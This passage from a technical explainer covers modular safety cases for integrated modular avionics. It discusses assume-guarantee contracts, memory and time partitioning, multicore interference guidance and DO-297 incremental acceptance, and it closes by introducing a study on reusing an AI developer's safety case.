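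A failure rate can also change while the assumption still holds. Suppose the sensor's supplier measured the rate of 0.002 with the load spread evenly between 0 and 60%, and readings were late only at loads above 50%, which made up a sixth of the tests. On an aircraft whose load is always between 50 and 60%, and so within the 60% limit, the rate could be about six times as high, or 0.012. A statistical contract therefore has to state how often each condition occurs, or give a rate that holds even in the worst condition.

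Confidence in an argument differs from the failure rate of a system. Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, propose calculating confidence with subjective logic, which divides an opinion about a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty that add up to 1. Under their usual settings, 18 successful tests and no failures give a belief of 18/20 = 0.9 and an uncertainty of 0.1. They also assign an opinion to each step of reasoning to represent how well the evidence or subclaim supports the claim above it.

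In their example, three pieces of evidence with beliefs of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 give the main claim a belief of 0.74, a disbelief of 0.05 and an uncertainty of 0.21. Even if the evidence were completely certain, the belief would reach only 0.86, because they gave each step of reasoning a belief of 0.95. Engineers can leave a claim conditional on its assumption, as in a contract, or combine their confidence in the claim with their confidence in the assumption to get an overall figure. If they combine them, they must count each assumption only once, or they will discount the claim twice.

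Herd and colleagues chose these numbers for illustration. They acknowledge that several of their rules require independent evidence and that real evidence often isn't independent, for example when several measurements use the same dataset or AI model. McGeorge and Glomsrud oppose numerical confidence because nobody has an objective way to assign the starting values. They would use a model of the ferry to calculate uncertainty about its distance from obstacles, and use the safety case to argue that people can trust the result. As long as the starting values depend on judgement, calculating confidence is probably more useful for finding the weakest step in an argument than for deciding whether a belief of 0.74 is enough.

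### What the contracts can leave out

The algebra can show that contracts fit together, but not that they cover everything that matters. The 70 milliseconds in the timing example start when the sensor takes a reading. Suppose the sensor takes a reading every 30 milliseconds and something dangerous happens just after one. The next reading is 30 milliseconds away, it takes up to 20 to arrive, and the controller may take another 50 to act on it, so the response can take 100 milliseconds. If safety requires a response within 80, the system is unsafe even though every assumption has been discharged, because none of the contracts covers how often the sensor takes readings.

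Contracts can also leave out whole guarantees. McGeorge and Glomsrud mention robotaxis that got in the way of emergency services. Contracts that covered only passengers and nearby road users could fit together and still omit patients waiting for an ambulance. McGeorge and Glomsrud leave it to experts in each field to establish that the contracts are complete, because contract theory doesn't describe how a particular system behaves.

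The algebra also doesn't supply evidence that a component satisfies its contract. The formula *M* ∩ *A* ⊆ *G* covers every behaviour the component allows under its assumptions, while a test examines one behaviour at a time. Sljivo (2018), in *Assurance Aware Contract-based Design for Safety-Critical Systems*, therefore argues that a supplier who wants others to reuse a component has to provide the safety argument and its evidence along with the contracts. A supplier can also make a contract trivial to satisfy by writing an assumption that no environment can meet. *A* is then empty, and every component satisfies the contract, including a broken one.

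Finally, the contracts may omit a way in which one component can disturb another, as the two garage-door documents did with the shared processor.

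## Showing that modules do not interfere with one another

Rushby requires partitioning for modular certification because the contracts between programs usually cover only the data that they share. A contract between an autopilot and an engine controller wouldn't normally state that a failed autopilot won't overwrite the engine controller's private memory or hold the processor too long. The platform has to enforce these requirements from outside, because a failed program can't be relied on to meet them even if they are in its contract. The non-interference module has to show that the platform does so.

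The hazard analysis for the whole system also depends on modules not interfering with one another. Rushby (1999), in *Partitioning in Avionics Architectures*, explains that aircraft certification aims to ensure that failures are independent if their combination could be catastrophic. For example, an aircraft should survive a serious design fault in the autothrottle if its other functions keep working. If the same fault can also disable the automatic landing system, the hazard analysis no longer holds. The function that causes the damage may keep working normally, so tests of that function could miss the problem. Rushby mentions the loss of the Phobos I spacecraft, in which a keyboard buffer overflowed into the memory of a critical flight control function.

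### Routes of interference

Kelly takes a list of four routes from DO-178B. The examples in this table are invented.

| Route | What it involves | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware resources | Processors, memory, timers, and input and output devices | A maintenance log uses the processor for too long, and navigation starts late. |
| Control coupling | One program's influence over how or when another runs | Navigation waits for a reply from fuel gauging, which has crashed. |
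| Data coupling | Shared data, including the processor's stacks and registers | Fuel gauging changes a register that navigation is still using. |
| Hardware failure | Faults in equipment that several programs use | A memory chip fails and corrupts the data of two programs. |

Partitioning can't fully address the last route. If the processor fails, every application on it stops. But each application would be just as vulnerable on a processor of its own, and aircraft designers protect critical functions by running copies on other processors. Rushby limits the purpose of partitioning to controlling the additional hazard that sharing creates.

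The European railway signalling standard EN 50129 classifies interactions by whether the designers intended them. Kelly describes the 1997 pre-standard version. An interaction may be intended, such as one component sending data to another, or unintended, such as electromagnetic interference between two pieces of equipment. Unintended effects can also travel along intended connections. For example, a failed computer may "babble", flooding a shared data bus with messages so that other computers can't use it.

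Babbling is harder to prevent than electromagnetic interference, because engineers can't remove the connection. They can use bus hardware that lets each computer transmit only in its own time slots, but a faulty computer could still send a harmful message in the correct slot. Rushby's example is the loss of the Clementine spacecraft. A software fault sent garbage over a bus with no checks, and a device on the bus interpreted it as a command to fire all the thrusters without limit. For devices that several applications share, he recommends a separate program that checks every command.

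### Partitioning memory and time

A partition is the protected share of a computer in which an application runs. Rushby proposes, as a "Gold Standard" for partitioning, that the system should contain faults just as well as an ideal system in which every partition has its own processor and devices, and dedicated lines connect the partitions. In an alternative version, the software in one partition must have no effect on the behaviour or performance of software in another.

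The alternative version is more useful to suppliers. If it holds, they can test an application on the real platform while the other partitions are empty, and the results stay valid when other companies' software fills those partitions. Rushby notes that this version needs qualification for applications that exchange data, since they are supposed to affect each other.

To partition memory, engineers usually rely on a memory management unit, a circuit that checks or translates the memory addresses a program uses. It works roughly like this:

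1. The kernel, the innermost part of the operating system, loads the unit with a table of the addresses that one application may use.
2. The kernel puts the processor into "user" mode, in which software can't change the table, and starts the application.
3. Whenever the application reads or writes memory, the unit looks up the address in the table.
4. If the application isn't allowed to use that address, the unit blocks the access and returns control to the kernel.
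5. At the end of the application's turn, the kernel saves the contents of the processor's registers, then loads the next application's registers and table.

Some devices can bypass these checks by writing directly to memory. A faulty application could, for example, instruct a disk controller to overwrite another application's data. Designers can prevent this by restricting the addresses the controller can produce. The unit that performs the checks can also fail. If radiation flips one bit in its table, one partition's memory accesses may repeatedly land in another's memory. Rushby therefore prefers simple units, ideally with addresses fixed in the wiring.

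To partition time, engineers can give each application a fixed window in a repeating schedule. Suppose navigation needs at most 16 milliseconds of processor time in every 50, and fuel gauging needs at most 8. The schedule could be:

| Time in each cycle | Use of the processor |
|---|---|
| 0–20 ms | Navigation |
| 20–21 ms | Kernel switches applications |
| 21–31 ms | Fuel gauging |
| 31–49 ms | Spare |
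| 49–50 ms | Kernel switches applications |

Suppose a fault at 25 milliseconds sends fuel gauging into an endless loop. The kernel has set a timer for 31 milliseconds, which interrupts the loop and returns control to the kernel. Navigation then starts at 50 milliseconds as usual, whereas without the timer it would never run again.

Interrupting a program may not be enough if it was using a resource that other programs need. Fuel gauging might have been halfway through updating a shared file, leaving it locked or inconsistent. The kernel could break the lock but couldn't repair the file. Rushby's solution is to give the file system its own partition, which handles requests from the other partitions and makes sure that one application's behaviour doesn't affect the service another receives.

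The spare time makes it easy to add an application. Engineers could run a maintenance log from 32 to 49 milliseconds, with another millisecond before it for switching. The windows for navigation and fuel gauging would stay the same, so neither application's safety case module would need a new timing argument.

The disadvantage is slower responses. If the pilot presses a button just after navigation reads its inputs at the start of its window, navigation won't detect the press for almost 50 milliseconds. It may then need another 16 to respond, up to 66 in total. The kernel can't start navigation early, because that would take time from another application. Engineers who want faster responses can give navigation several shorter windows in each cycle, but then the processor spends more of its time switching between applications.

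### Evidence that partitioning works

The schedule and the memory table are only a design. To support the claim that applications don't interfere with one another, engineers need evidence that the design blocks the known routes of interference, that the hardware and kernel implement it correctly, and that each aircraft has the right tables.

Mathematical proof can help with the design. For NASA, DiVito (1998) wrote a formal model of partitioning in the language of PVS, a proof-checking system, and demonstrated it on three candidate designs based on features of real systems. But a proof about a model doesn't show that the processor behaves like the model. Rushby cites a list of 102 bugs reported by 1995 in versions of Intel's 80x86 processors, and reports that ordinary programs could halt some commercial processors. Engineers therefore need to know the faults of the exact version of the chip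 they use.

The kernel has to be at least as trustworthy as the most critical application it protects. On the Magellan spacecraft, a design fault in the kernel caused a program to run in a loop that did nothing except reset the watchdog timer, which was meant to catch runaway programs. The resets kept the timer from going off, and Magellan recovered only because another part of the system reset the computer.

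Engineers can test against the alternative Gold Standard by recording navigation's outputs and timing with the other partitions empty, then filling those partitions with programs that try to overwrite navigation's memory, overrun their own time windows and flood the bus. If navigation's outputs or timing change, the engineers have failed to block a route for interference. Even if nothing changes, the test covers only the attacks that someone thought of.

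Compliance with an interface standard is not enough to show that modules do not interfere with one another. ARINC 653 defines how applications use the services of a partitioned operating system, which makes the applications easier to move between platforms. Rapita Systems, which sells tools for testing avionics software, quotes the standard's warning that compliance does not assure robust partitioning.

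### Multicore processors

The schedule above works because only one application runs at a time. A multicore processor can run several applications at once, each on a different core. The cores often share a cache, a small, fast memory that holds copies of recently used data. If fuel gauging fills the cache with its data, navigation has to fetch more of its own data from main memory, which is slower. A core may also have to wait while another core uses main memory or the connections to it.

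*Towards Predictable Real-Time Performance on Multi-Core Platforms*, a 2016 dissertation, cites a measurement in which cache interference on a four-core processor increased a task's response time by up to 40%. Suppose engineers move fuel gauging to a second core, while navigation keeps its 20-millisecond window on the first. If navigation's time also rose by 40%, from 16 milliseconds to 22.4, the kernel would interrupt it before it finished, even though fuel gauging had stayed within its own memory and time. The 40% comes from one older experiment, so it is neither a typical figure nor an upper limit.

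The slowdown also depends on which applications run together, as *Providing High and Controllable Performance in Multicore Systems Through Shared Resource Management* (2015) illustrates with a benchmark program. *Tight Cache Contention Analysis for WCET Estimation on Multicore Systems* (2025) gives a program a separate worst-case execution time for each of several programs it might run beside. If navigation's worst-case time is valid only when navigation runs beside the current version of fuel gauging, an update to fuel gauging can invalidate evidence in navigation's module of the safety case, even if the two applications never exchange data.

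European and American regulators give almost identical guidance on this in EASA's *AMC 20-193 Use of multi-core processors* (2022) and the FAA's *Use of Multi-Core Processors* (2024). The guidance applies if the hardware or any application is at assurance level A, B or C, the three most demanding levels. Manufacturers can use other methods if the regulator accepts them.

The guidance defines an interference channel as a property of the platform that may cause interference between applications. Manufacturers are expected to identify these channels, choose ways to limit their effects, and verify that these methods work. For example, they might give each core its own part of the cache or switch some cores off. They also have to show that the applications' combined demands don't exceed what the processor and its internal connections can supply. At level C, they may skip the analysis of interference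 channels if the safety analysis doesn't require robust partitioning.

What manufacturers can show about partitioning determines how they may test the applications:

| What the manufacturer has shown | Permitted testing |
|---|---|
| The platform robustly partitions both resources and time | Test each application, and find its worst-case time, separately |
| Interference with a particular application is prevented or limited | Test that application separately |
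| Neither, or no analysis of interference | Test on the actual processor with all the software running |

Robust partitioning of time means that no application exceeds its allotted execution time, however many other cores are busy. If engineers can't show this, or at least limit the interference with a particular application, that application's supplier can't complete the evidence alone, and any later change to another application may mean repeating the tests.

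The guidance also assumes that applications stay on the same core once the system has started. EASA allows switching between configurations that engineers have qualified in advance, but the guidance does not cover free reallocation during flight. This limits the flexibility that attracted engineers to IMA.

In *Incremental Assurance of Multicore Integrated Modular Avionics (IMA)*, Matthews and VanderLeest (2021) propose verifying partitioning with interference generators, programs that deliberately compete for the shared hardware. Suppose navigation takes 16 milliseconds alone and at most 19 while generators on every other core use the cache and memory as heavily as they can. Navigation still fits its 20-millisecond window. That result should hold beside any application that interferes less than the generators do, so navigation's safety case module doesn't have to specify which applications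 run on the other cores.

It is hard to know whether the generators have produced the worst case, because much of the interference happens in mechanisms that the chipmaker keeps secret. This secrecy is also why EASA considers simulations less likely than tests on the real processor to reveal errors. EASA suggests that manufacturers consider a "safety net", a separate safeguard that detects and contains failures of the processor whatever their cause.

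### Dangerous combinations of working functions

Even perfect partitioning would only stop applications from interfering with each other through the computer they share. In *Improving Hazard Analysis and Certification of Integrated Modular Avionics*, Fleming and Leveson argue that applications can still interact dangerously through the data they are meant to exchange.

One of their examples is an incident on a Boeing 747. The flaps on the front edge of its wings, which give extra lift at low speed, were designed to retract automatically when the thrust reversers unlocked on both inboard or both outboard engines, because the exhaust could damage them. This is sensible after landing, but during one take-off two engines sent false signals that their reversers had unlocked, and some of the flaps retracted for about 23 seconds. The crew received stall warnings without knowing why, and kept the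 aircraft flying until the flaps extended again. Partitioning would not have prevented this, because the signals arrived by the intended route and the flap logic responded as designed.

False signals are faults, so a conventional analysis could have considered them. In the other example, nothing fails, but a signal is ambiguous. A flap controller sends a "flaps extended" signal to other systems. This could mean that the flaps have left the retracted position, which happens almost immediately, or that they have reached their first extended position, which may take 5 to 10 seconds. It could also refer to the position of the pilot's lever, which may not match the flaps if the hydraulics have failed.

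The cockpit display needs the signal to mean that the flaps have reached the extended position, or the crew may think the flaps are extended before they are. The thrust reverser controller needs the signal as soon as the flaps leave the retracted position, because the exhaust could hit them from then on. Either definition of the signal is wrong for one of the systems. The display and the reverser controller don't exchange any data, so engineers could easily assume they are independent.

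An obvious reply is that partitioning was never meant to solve this problem, which belongs to the analysis of the whole aircraft. Kelly's architecture has a module for interactions between applications, and Pygott's template requires evidence that each application does what the other applications depend on it to do. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* explains that the aircraft-level analysis must consider malfunctions and unintended functions as well as the loss of a function.

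Fleming and Leveson agree that partitioning is valuable and necessary, but they object that the usual methods of analysis start from component failures and so can miss hazards in which every component works as designed. This seems right, so a safety case needs a method for finding these hazards as well as a place to address them.

Fleming and Leveson propose extending System-Theoretic Process Analysis, the method that DNV used for its ferry. After the usual search for unsafe commands, analysts list every variable that more than one controller uses, such as flap position, and check whether the controllers interpret it consistently. If they don't, engineers change the design and re-examine the parts of the analysis whose assumptions have changed. In the flap example, choosing a single definition solves the display's problem but not the reverser's, so the controller probably has to send more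 than one signal. They worked through this small example by hand, and acknowledge that working by hand could be a significant limitation on larger systems.

The example also shows how engineers can misjudge the effects of a change. The flap team could redefine "extended" without altering the signal's name or format. The interface document would stay the same, so the change would appear to affect only the flap system. To prevent this, the contract has to state what the signal means physically, and the engineers of the receiving systems have to review any change to that meaning, because the flap team may not know how those systems use the signal.

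## Getting modules accepted one at a time under DO-297

Partitioning and contracts let companies develop the parts of an IMA system separately. This saves more work if the aviation authority also accepts the evidence about each part separately, so that nobody has to go through all the evidence again when one part changes. The main guidance on this is DO-297, *Integrated Modular Avionics (IMA) Development Guidance and Certification Considerations* (2005), from RTCA, an American organisation that writes aviation standards. RTCA's European counterpart, EUROCAE, published an equivalent, ED-124, in 2007.

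In incremental acceptance, a supplier shows that an IMA module, an application or a complete IMA system meets its requirements, and the authority gives credit for this towards certifying the aircraft. The "modules" in DO-297 are hardware or software that provides resources to applications, so they are different from the modules of a safety case.

DO-297 is guidance, and companies can use other methods if the authority agrees. The FAA, the American authority, explains how to use DO-297 in its advisory circular AC 20-170 (2013), titled *Integrated Modular Avionics Development, Verification, Integration, and Approval*. The European equivalent is EASA's *AMC 20-170 Integrated modular avionics (IMA)* (2018).

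### Roles and related standards

DO-297 defines six roles, which Krodel and Romanski (2008), in *Handbook for Real-Time Operating Systems Integration and Component Integration Considerations*, describe in a research report for the FAA:

| Role | Main responsibility |
|---|---|
| Platform or IMA module supplier | Provides the hardware, operating system and shared services |
| Application supplier | Provides a function, such as fuel gauging, that runs on the platform |
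| IMA system integrator | Combines the platform and applications, and allocates memory, time and communications |
| Certification applicant | Shows the authority that the aircraft meets the regulations |
| Certification authority | Decides whether to approve the aircraft |
| Maintenance organisation | Keeps the system in an approved state during service |

One company can have several roles, and an aircraft manufacturer might be both applicant and integrator.

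Suppliers working under DO-297 still follow the older standards for software (DO-178), electronic hardware (DO-254) and environmental tests such as vibration (DO-160). DO-297 adds tasks that arise because applications share a computer. For example, the platform supplier has to document the shared services, and the integrator has to check that the applications' demands fit together. EASA warns that meeting the software or hardware standard may not be enough to complete one of DO-297's tasks.

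Suppliers often can't satisfy every objective of these standards alone. A company that sells an operating system to many customers may not know which aircraft will use it, so it can't trace its software requirements back to the aircraft's requirements. It can claim partial credit if it records which objectives remain and what another company must do to complete them. Krodel and Romanski want the plans to show who takes over each unfinished objective, because responsibility often passes from one company to another.

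### The six tasks

DO-297 divides the work into six tasks. The first four cover a new system, from its parts up to the aircraft, and the last two cover change and reuse.

| Task | Who does most of the work | Typical documents |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Module acceptance | Platform or IMA module supplier | Acceptance plan, requirements specification, configuration index, accomplishment summary, user guide |
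| 2. Application acceptance | Application supplier | Software and hardware certification plans, interface specification, accomplishment summary |
| 3. IMA system acceptance | Integrator | IMA system certification plan, verification and validation plan, configuration data, test results |
| 4. Aircraft integration | Applicant | Aircraft-level certification plan, safety assessments, ground and flight test results |
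| 5. Change | Whoever makes the change, with the integrator and applicant | Change impact analysis, revised configuration index, new test results |
| 6. Reuse | Integrator or applicant on the new project | Original acceptance data, comparison of the old and new uses |

A configuration index lists the exact version of everything in a product. An accomplishment summary reports what the supplier did and which objectives it met. Companies can use other titles or combine documents, as long as the content is there.

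Suppose one company supplies a platform, and two others supply the navigation and fuel gauging applications from the earlier partitioning example. In every 50 milliseconds, navigation has a window of 20 milliseconds and fuel gauging has a window of 10.

In Task 1, the platform supplier tests the operating system, the partitioning and the monitoring of faults. It also writes a user guide with the platform's usage domain, which EASA defines as "an exhaustive list of conditions" that users must respect if the IMA module is to keep its documented characteristics. The list for this platform might include these conditions:

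- each application's window lasts at least 5 milliseconds;
- all the applications together send at most 2,000 messages a second;
- the air in the equipment cabinet stays below 55°C.

If users meet its conditions, the platform supplier guarantees that every application gets its memory and its window of processor time, and that every message arrives within 2 milliseconds. Once the platform has been accepted, application suppliers can rely on these guarantees without testing the operating system themselves. The platform performs no aircraft function by itself, so its supplier can work out that it might overheat, but can't judge how dangerous that would be without knowing which functions would stop.

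In Task 2, each application supplier shows that its software works on the platform and stays within the usage domain. Navigation sends 900 messages a second and fuel gauging sends 300. Krodel and Romanski recommend that the supplier and integrator agree on the minimum resources the application needs and test the application with those resources. If navigation's supplier tested with the whole processor, it might not notice that the software was too slow for a 20-millisecond window. The credit from this task covers how each application behaves alone. If the platform has robust partitioning, the integrator may not have to repeat all the tests with both applications installed.

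Task 3 is the first time anyone has to consider the applications together. The integrator adds up their message rates and gets 1,200 messages a second, which is within the limit. Two applications that each sent 1,500 could both have passed Task 2, but together they would exceed the limit. The integrator also confirms that each application has the same settings as in its earlier tests, and measures the traffic on the data bus.

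The settings need evidence too, because a mistake in the table of windows or memory addresses could undo the partitioning. Regulators expect engineers to treat this table like software, at the same assurance level as the component that uses it. If a program generates the table and the engineers have no other way to detect its errors, they have to qualify the program too. At assurance level A, the program needs the strictest of five qualification levels.

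Problems that appear in Task 3 can require a lot of rework. Krodel and Romanski give the example of a timing fault. If an application slightly exceeds one of the operating system's limits, the fix may be simple. If the application's designers overlooked an assumption, they may have to redesign part of the system. If the fault is in the operating system's scheduler, the platform may lose its credit altogether, and everyone who relied on it has to reconsider their own evidence.

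In Task 4, the applicant installs the system and shows that the aircraft as a whole meets the regulations. EASA sees little in this task that is specific to IMA. The applicant still has to assess the effects of failures on the aircraft and test how the system works with other equipment. If the system supports functions the aircraft can't safely lose, the applicant also has to test the integrated system against lightning and strong radio fields, using wiring that represents the real installation. Acceptance of the platform and applications contributes evidence to this task but doesn't replace the final approval.

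Under the FAA's 2013 circular, the authority won't accept a later task until it has accepted everything that task depends on, but the companies can still do some of the work in a different order. EASA lets applicants move objectives between tasks if their plans account for all of them.

### Replacing one application

Suppose the fuel gauging supplier releases a version that measures fuel more accurately when the aircraft banks. The new version needs 9 milliseconds instead of 8 and sends 400 messages a second instead of 300. The rest of its interface stays the same. This is a change under Task 5, so the companies first analyse its possible effects on the platform, on the allocation of resources and on each application.

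| Evidence | Kept or repeated |
|---|---|
| Task 1, platform | Kept |
| Task 2, navigation | Kept |
| Task 2, fuel gauging | Repeated wherever the new software affects it |
| Task 3, resources | Rechecked: 9 ms fits the 10 ms window, and the total is 1,300 messages a second |
| Task 3, integration | Tests of data exchanged with fuel gauging repeated; most others kept |
| Task 4, aircraft | Fuel display and low-fuel warning tested again; others kept if the analysis justifies it |

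The companies can keep this much because the system is composable, which means integrating a new application doesn't invalidate any requirement engineers have already verified for the others. Composability depends on the platform's partitioning, which is harder to show on a multicore processor.

The update would take more work if the new version needed 14 milliseconds. The integrator could use some of the spare time to extend that version's window from 10 milliseconds to 16, but would then have to verify the schedule again. Navigation's window would stay the same, and so would the evidence for it.

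If the new version instead sent 1,200 messages a second, the total would rise to 2,100. The platform would be outside its usage domain, so its supplier would no longer guarantee that messages arrive within 2 milliseconds, even for navigation, which hasn't changed. The fuel gauging supplier could make its software send fewer messages, or the platform supplier could reopen Task 1, test its product at a higher rate and extend the usage domain.

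This works only if the companies tell each other about their changes. Both regulators expect them to agree in advance how they will do so and who will analyse the effects at each level. The agreement must also cover changes during development, starting when one company delivers a component for another to use.

Approved changes also create a problem in service, because airlines may stock old and new versions of the same part. The FAA advises designers to assume that every version of a hardware component will still be in use somewhere, unless someone has made a specific effort to remove the old ones. Some combinations of hardware and software will not be approved for flight. The FAA strongly recommends that the IMA system check its own configuration and report an invalid one in a way that grounds the aircraft until someone corrects the configuration.

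### Reuse on another aircraft

Task 6 applies when a company wants to use an accepted IMA module or application on a different aircraft. DO-297 doesn't let the integrator carry over the acceptance of a whole IMA system or its installation, so the integrator must repeat Tasks 3 and 4 for each aircraft. If those two tasks made up half of a project's cost, reusing every IMA module and application unchanged could save at most the other half.

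The original developer should also have stated in the first project's certification plans that it intended the component to be reused. The FAA treats a component as newly developed if it was not designed for reuse and has no acceptance letter.

The condition on software is harder to meet. DO-297 allows reuse of accepted software if it runs on the "same target hardware" and the new aircraft uses it in the same way. The FAA thinks the hardware will probably have changed, because electronic parts develop quickly and soon go out of production. A processor from the same family doesn't automatically count as the same hardware. If the hardware differs, the applicant has to ensure that the software meets all the objectives of DO-178B and DO-297, and explain how it will show this, though some of the old evidence may still help.

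Environmental tests have a similar limitation. A cabinet in a helicopter vibrates differently from one in an airliner, and test results can also depend on how the equipment was mounted or how long its wires were. The new integrator has to compare all the test conditions with those on its own aircraft, then justify each difference or repeat that part of the test.

The integrator will probably need more information for these comparisons than the original acceptance documents contain. A supplier that doesn't want to give its data directly to another company can place it in escrow with a third party. Companies can also disagree about who owns the evidence, since one may have paid for the work while another did it. The FAA strongly suggests that they settle ownership at the start of the first project.

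### Acceptance letters, equipment authorisations and approval to install

A company can receive three kinds of official recognition for its work on an IMA system, and they have different legal effects.

Only approval to install permits an aircraft to carry the system. The authority grants it as part of the certificate for an aircraft or engine type, or for a later modification. It applies to the complete system in a particular configuration.

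In an acceptance letter, the FAA states that it has accepted the evidence for one version of an IMA module or application. The supplier, integrator or applicant can ask for one, but the letter is optional and does not affect whether the FAA approves the aircraft. It is meant to make later reuse easier. A company can reuse the component without another review of the accepted evidence if the component is unchanged, the new use is within the letter's limits, and the FAA's engineer on the new project has no concerns. The FAA can still ask to see that evidence if it has no other way to answer a specific question.

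The FAA issues these letters only for components that are part of an aircraft or engine project, and normally after that project is complete. It may issue one earlier for something that doesn't depend on the aircraft, such as an operating system. It doesn't issue letters to companies based outside the United States. Any change to the component invalidates the letter, and the company has to apply again to get a new one.

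The FAA can also cancel a letter, for example if the component contributed to an accident or if its developers worked from faulty requirements that could make an aircraft less safe. Cancellation prevents other projects from reusing that version until the problem is solved. It doesn't ground aircraft that already have the component. If those aircraft need correction, the FAA issues a separate order called an airworthiness directive.

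The third kind is a technical standard order (TSO) authorisation. A TSO sets a minimum standard for a type of equipment, and the authorisation recognises that a manufacturer's product meets it. Two TSOs apply specifically to IMA. TSO-C153a covers platforms and IMA modules, and TSO-C214 covers equipment that performs an aircraft function by running applications on a platform authorised under TSO-C153a. Their European equivalents are ETSO-2C153 and ETSO-C214.

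| Authorisation | Credit | Work that remains before installation approval |
|---|---|---|
| TSO-C153a | Task 1 | Tasks 2, 3 and 4 |
| TSO-C214, open class | Task 1, and Task 2 for applications that the new work doesn't affect | Task 2 for new or changed applications, then Tasks 3 and 4 |
| TSO-C214, closed class | Tasks 1, 2 and 3 | Installation on the aircraft |

In every case, the applicant must also justify how much credit it claims. Other companies can still add applications to open-class equipment. In the example, a company could sell the platform and fuel gauging as open-class equipment, and a customer could add navigation. If the company sold the platform with both applications as closed-class equipment, the customer would in effect be buying a conventional avionics box.

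An authorisation doesn't show that the equipment suits a particular aircraft. Some of the necessary tests can't be done on a part by itself. In its guidance on the original TSO-C153, the FAA left out tests for temperature and vibration because the results depend on what else is in the cabinet. It left out tests for lightning and radio interference partly because the results can depend on the software as well. These tests come later, when the manufacturer knows the real configuration.

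The supplier of an application may also be unable to get an authorisation for its software alone. Under the FAA's 2013 circular, a company can apply for an authorisation that covers an aircraft function only if it controls the design and quality of the complete article, including the hardware. The fuel gauging supplier in the example controls only its own software, so it would have to ask for an acceptance letter or get credit for its work through the customer's project.

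### How the American and European guidance differ

The main difference is that EASA says acceptance letters are "not feasible in the EASA context" because it can certify only specific aircraft, changes to them, and equipment with its own authorisation. It cannot transfer credit from one aircraft's certificate to another, so a company can claim formal credit only through an authorisation.

European companies can still reuse evidence without formal credit, and EASA describes two ways to do it. Within one project, the applicant can review and accept the work on a component and use the result to reduce later testing. The applicant can also bring in components and evidence from an earlier project. In both cases, the applicant takes full responsibility for the evidence. For a reused component, EASA decides case by case which parts of the demonstration the applicant can leave out, such as some reviews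 of the software's development.

The practical difference may be smaller than it sounds, because an American acceptance letter doesn't transfer responsibility either. Under both systems, the applicant has to show that the component suits the new aircraft. The letter adds some predictability, since the company knows in advance which evidence the FAA has accepted and under what limits.

The American guidance may also be moving closer to the European. The FAA has published AC 20-170A, *Integrated Modular Avionics (IMA)*, as a draft revision of its 2013 circular. Much of the draft's text matches EASA's, including the two informal routes to credit and the formal one through an authorisation. It drops the 2013 circular's chapter on how to obtain acceptance letters but doesn't repeat EASA's statement that such letters are impossible. DO-297 still describes them, so their future is unclear. In May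 2026 the revision was still available as a draft for public comment, without an issue date. The 2013 circular stays in force until the FAA issues the final version, which is meant to cancel it.

### Assumptions and guarantees without a GSN argument

DO-297 sets objectives and requires the companies to supply data showing that they have met them. It doesn't require a safety case in GSN or any other notation, and a GSN argument wouldn't earn credit if some of the data were missing.

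Several of the required items nevertheless have a similar function to the parts of a modular safety case:

| DO-297 item | Closest equivalent in a modular safety case |
|---|---|
| Usage domain | The assumptions of an assume-guarantee contract |
| Characteristics documented in the user guide | The guarantees |
| Objectives with partial credit | Goals needing support |
| Open problem reports | Known limits on a guarantee, or reasons to doubt it |
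| Check of all the applications against the usage domain | Discharging the assumptions |

Krodel and Romanski use "commitment" for anything about one component that requires action or communication by another, including assumptions, performance limits and configuration restrictions. They suggest a single document that lists every commitment or gives its location, so that the integrator can confirm that someone has dealt with each one. The document would be useful, but it would mix assumptions with guarantees. Engineers who wanted to use the algebra of contracts would first have to separate them and state them more precisely.

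Open problem reports deserve particular attention. They describe faults that a supplier knows about but hasn't corrected, often because they seem harmless. Suppose the platform supplier has found that the file service sometimes loses log entries longer than 4 kilobytes. The old fuel gauging software writes only short entries, so the fault doesn't affect it. The new version writes longer ones and relies on them to detect a leak. The platform hasn't changed, and the new software may pass its tests if the fault is rare, but the combination is unsafe.

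On a shared platform, one such fault can affect many functions. EASA therefore asks the applicant to evaluate each report for its effect on the shared service, and then on every aircraft function that uses that service. If the solution is a workaround, such as keeping log entries short, the user guide has to include it. The applicant also has to show that the workaround works and that the application suppliers have adopted it. In contract terms, the workaround is a new assumption that every supplier using the file service has to discharge.

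Unlike the avionics group's contracts, DO-297's data has no place for the reasoning between two claims. The integrator can record that the platform passed its partitioning tests and that navigation is within the usage domain, but no objective requires a separate argument for why these facts are enough to keep navigation safe from a fault in fuel gauging. Much of that reasoning is implicit in the choice of objectives. This makes approval more predictable for ordinary systems but helps less with an unusual one, where the standard objectives might not cover the main risk. A company could also write a modular safety case and use the DO-297 data as evidence, but it would have to pay for both.

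### Difficulties in practice

EASA wrote in 2018 that the use of IMA had expanded rapidly over two decades. Companies evidently get these systems certified, but that isn't evidence that accepting the parts separately saves much work. The FAA says that reuse reduces certification effort without making the system less safe, but neither regulator's guidance gives figures for the saving. The avionics group's trial of modular safety cases didn't produce any either.

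Krodel and Romanski interviewed suppliers of platforms, operating systems and applications, and many of the difficulties they describe come from dividing the work between companies. Each supplier may use its own method and software for recording requirements, which makes it hard to trace an aircraft requirement through the whole system. Each may also have its own way of reporting problems, so the integrator needs agreements that let it follow a fault from one company's records to another's.

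The integrator may not know enough about the applications to judge whether they work correctly. It can check that fuel gauging receives its agreed inputs and resources, but not be able to tell whether the fuel figure is right. It has to rely on the application supplier's evidence for that, just as the application supplier relies on the evidence for the platform. If something goes wrong in service, engineers from several companies may have to look for the cause together, even if some of their components turn out not to be at fault. Krodel and Romanski suggest arranging this in advance. They add that a company using an existing operating system may need a separate maintenance contract to get help from the operating system's supplier.

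Suppliers can also find it difficult to collect evidence about their own part. Developers told Krodel and Romanski that there are usually limits on how they can observe software running on an IMA platform. An application supplier should therefore find out early whether the platform's test interfaces let it verify everything it needs to. If they don't, the supplier may have to leave some objectives to the integrator, who knows less about the application.

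The platform also often changes during a project. Krodel and Romanski report that it isn't unusual for suppliers to produce several versions of the operating system and its supporting software. The platform supplier can seek acceptance early, which gives the application suppliers something stable to work with, but later corrections may reopen the evidence. If it waits until the design has settled, the application suppliers have to do much of their work on a platform that nobody has accepted yet.

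## Using an AI developer's safety case inside a customer's

Under DO-297, an application supplier can rely on an accepted platform because the platform's usage domain lists the conditions the supplier must respect. A company that builds products with a frontier AI model needs something similar from the model's developer. Barrett and colleagues spent 12 weeks testing whether a published safety case could meet this need. They tried to use Google DeepMind's safety case for its Gemini 2.5 model as a component of a safety case for an invented customer, RobotCorp.

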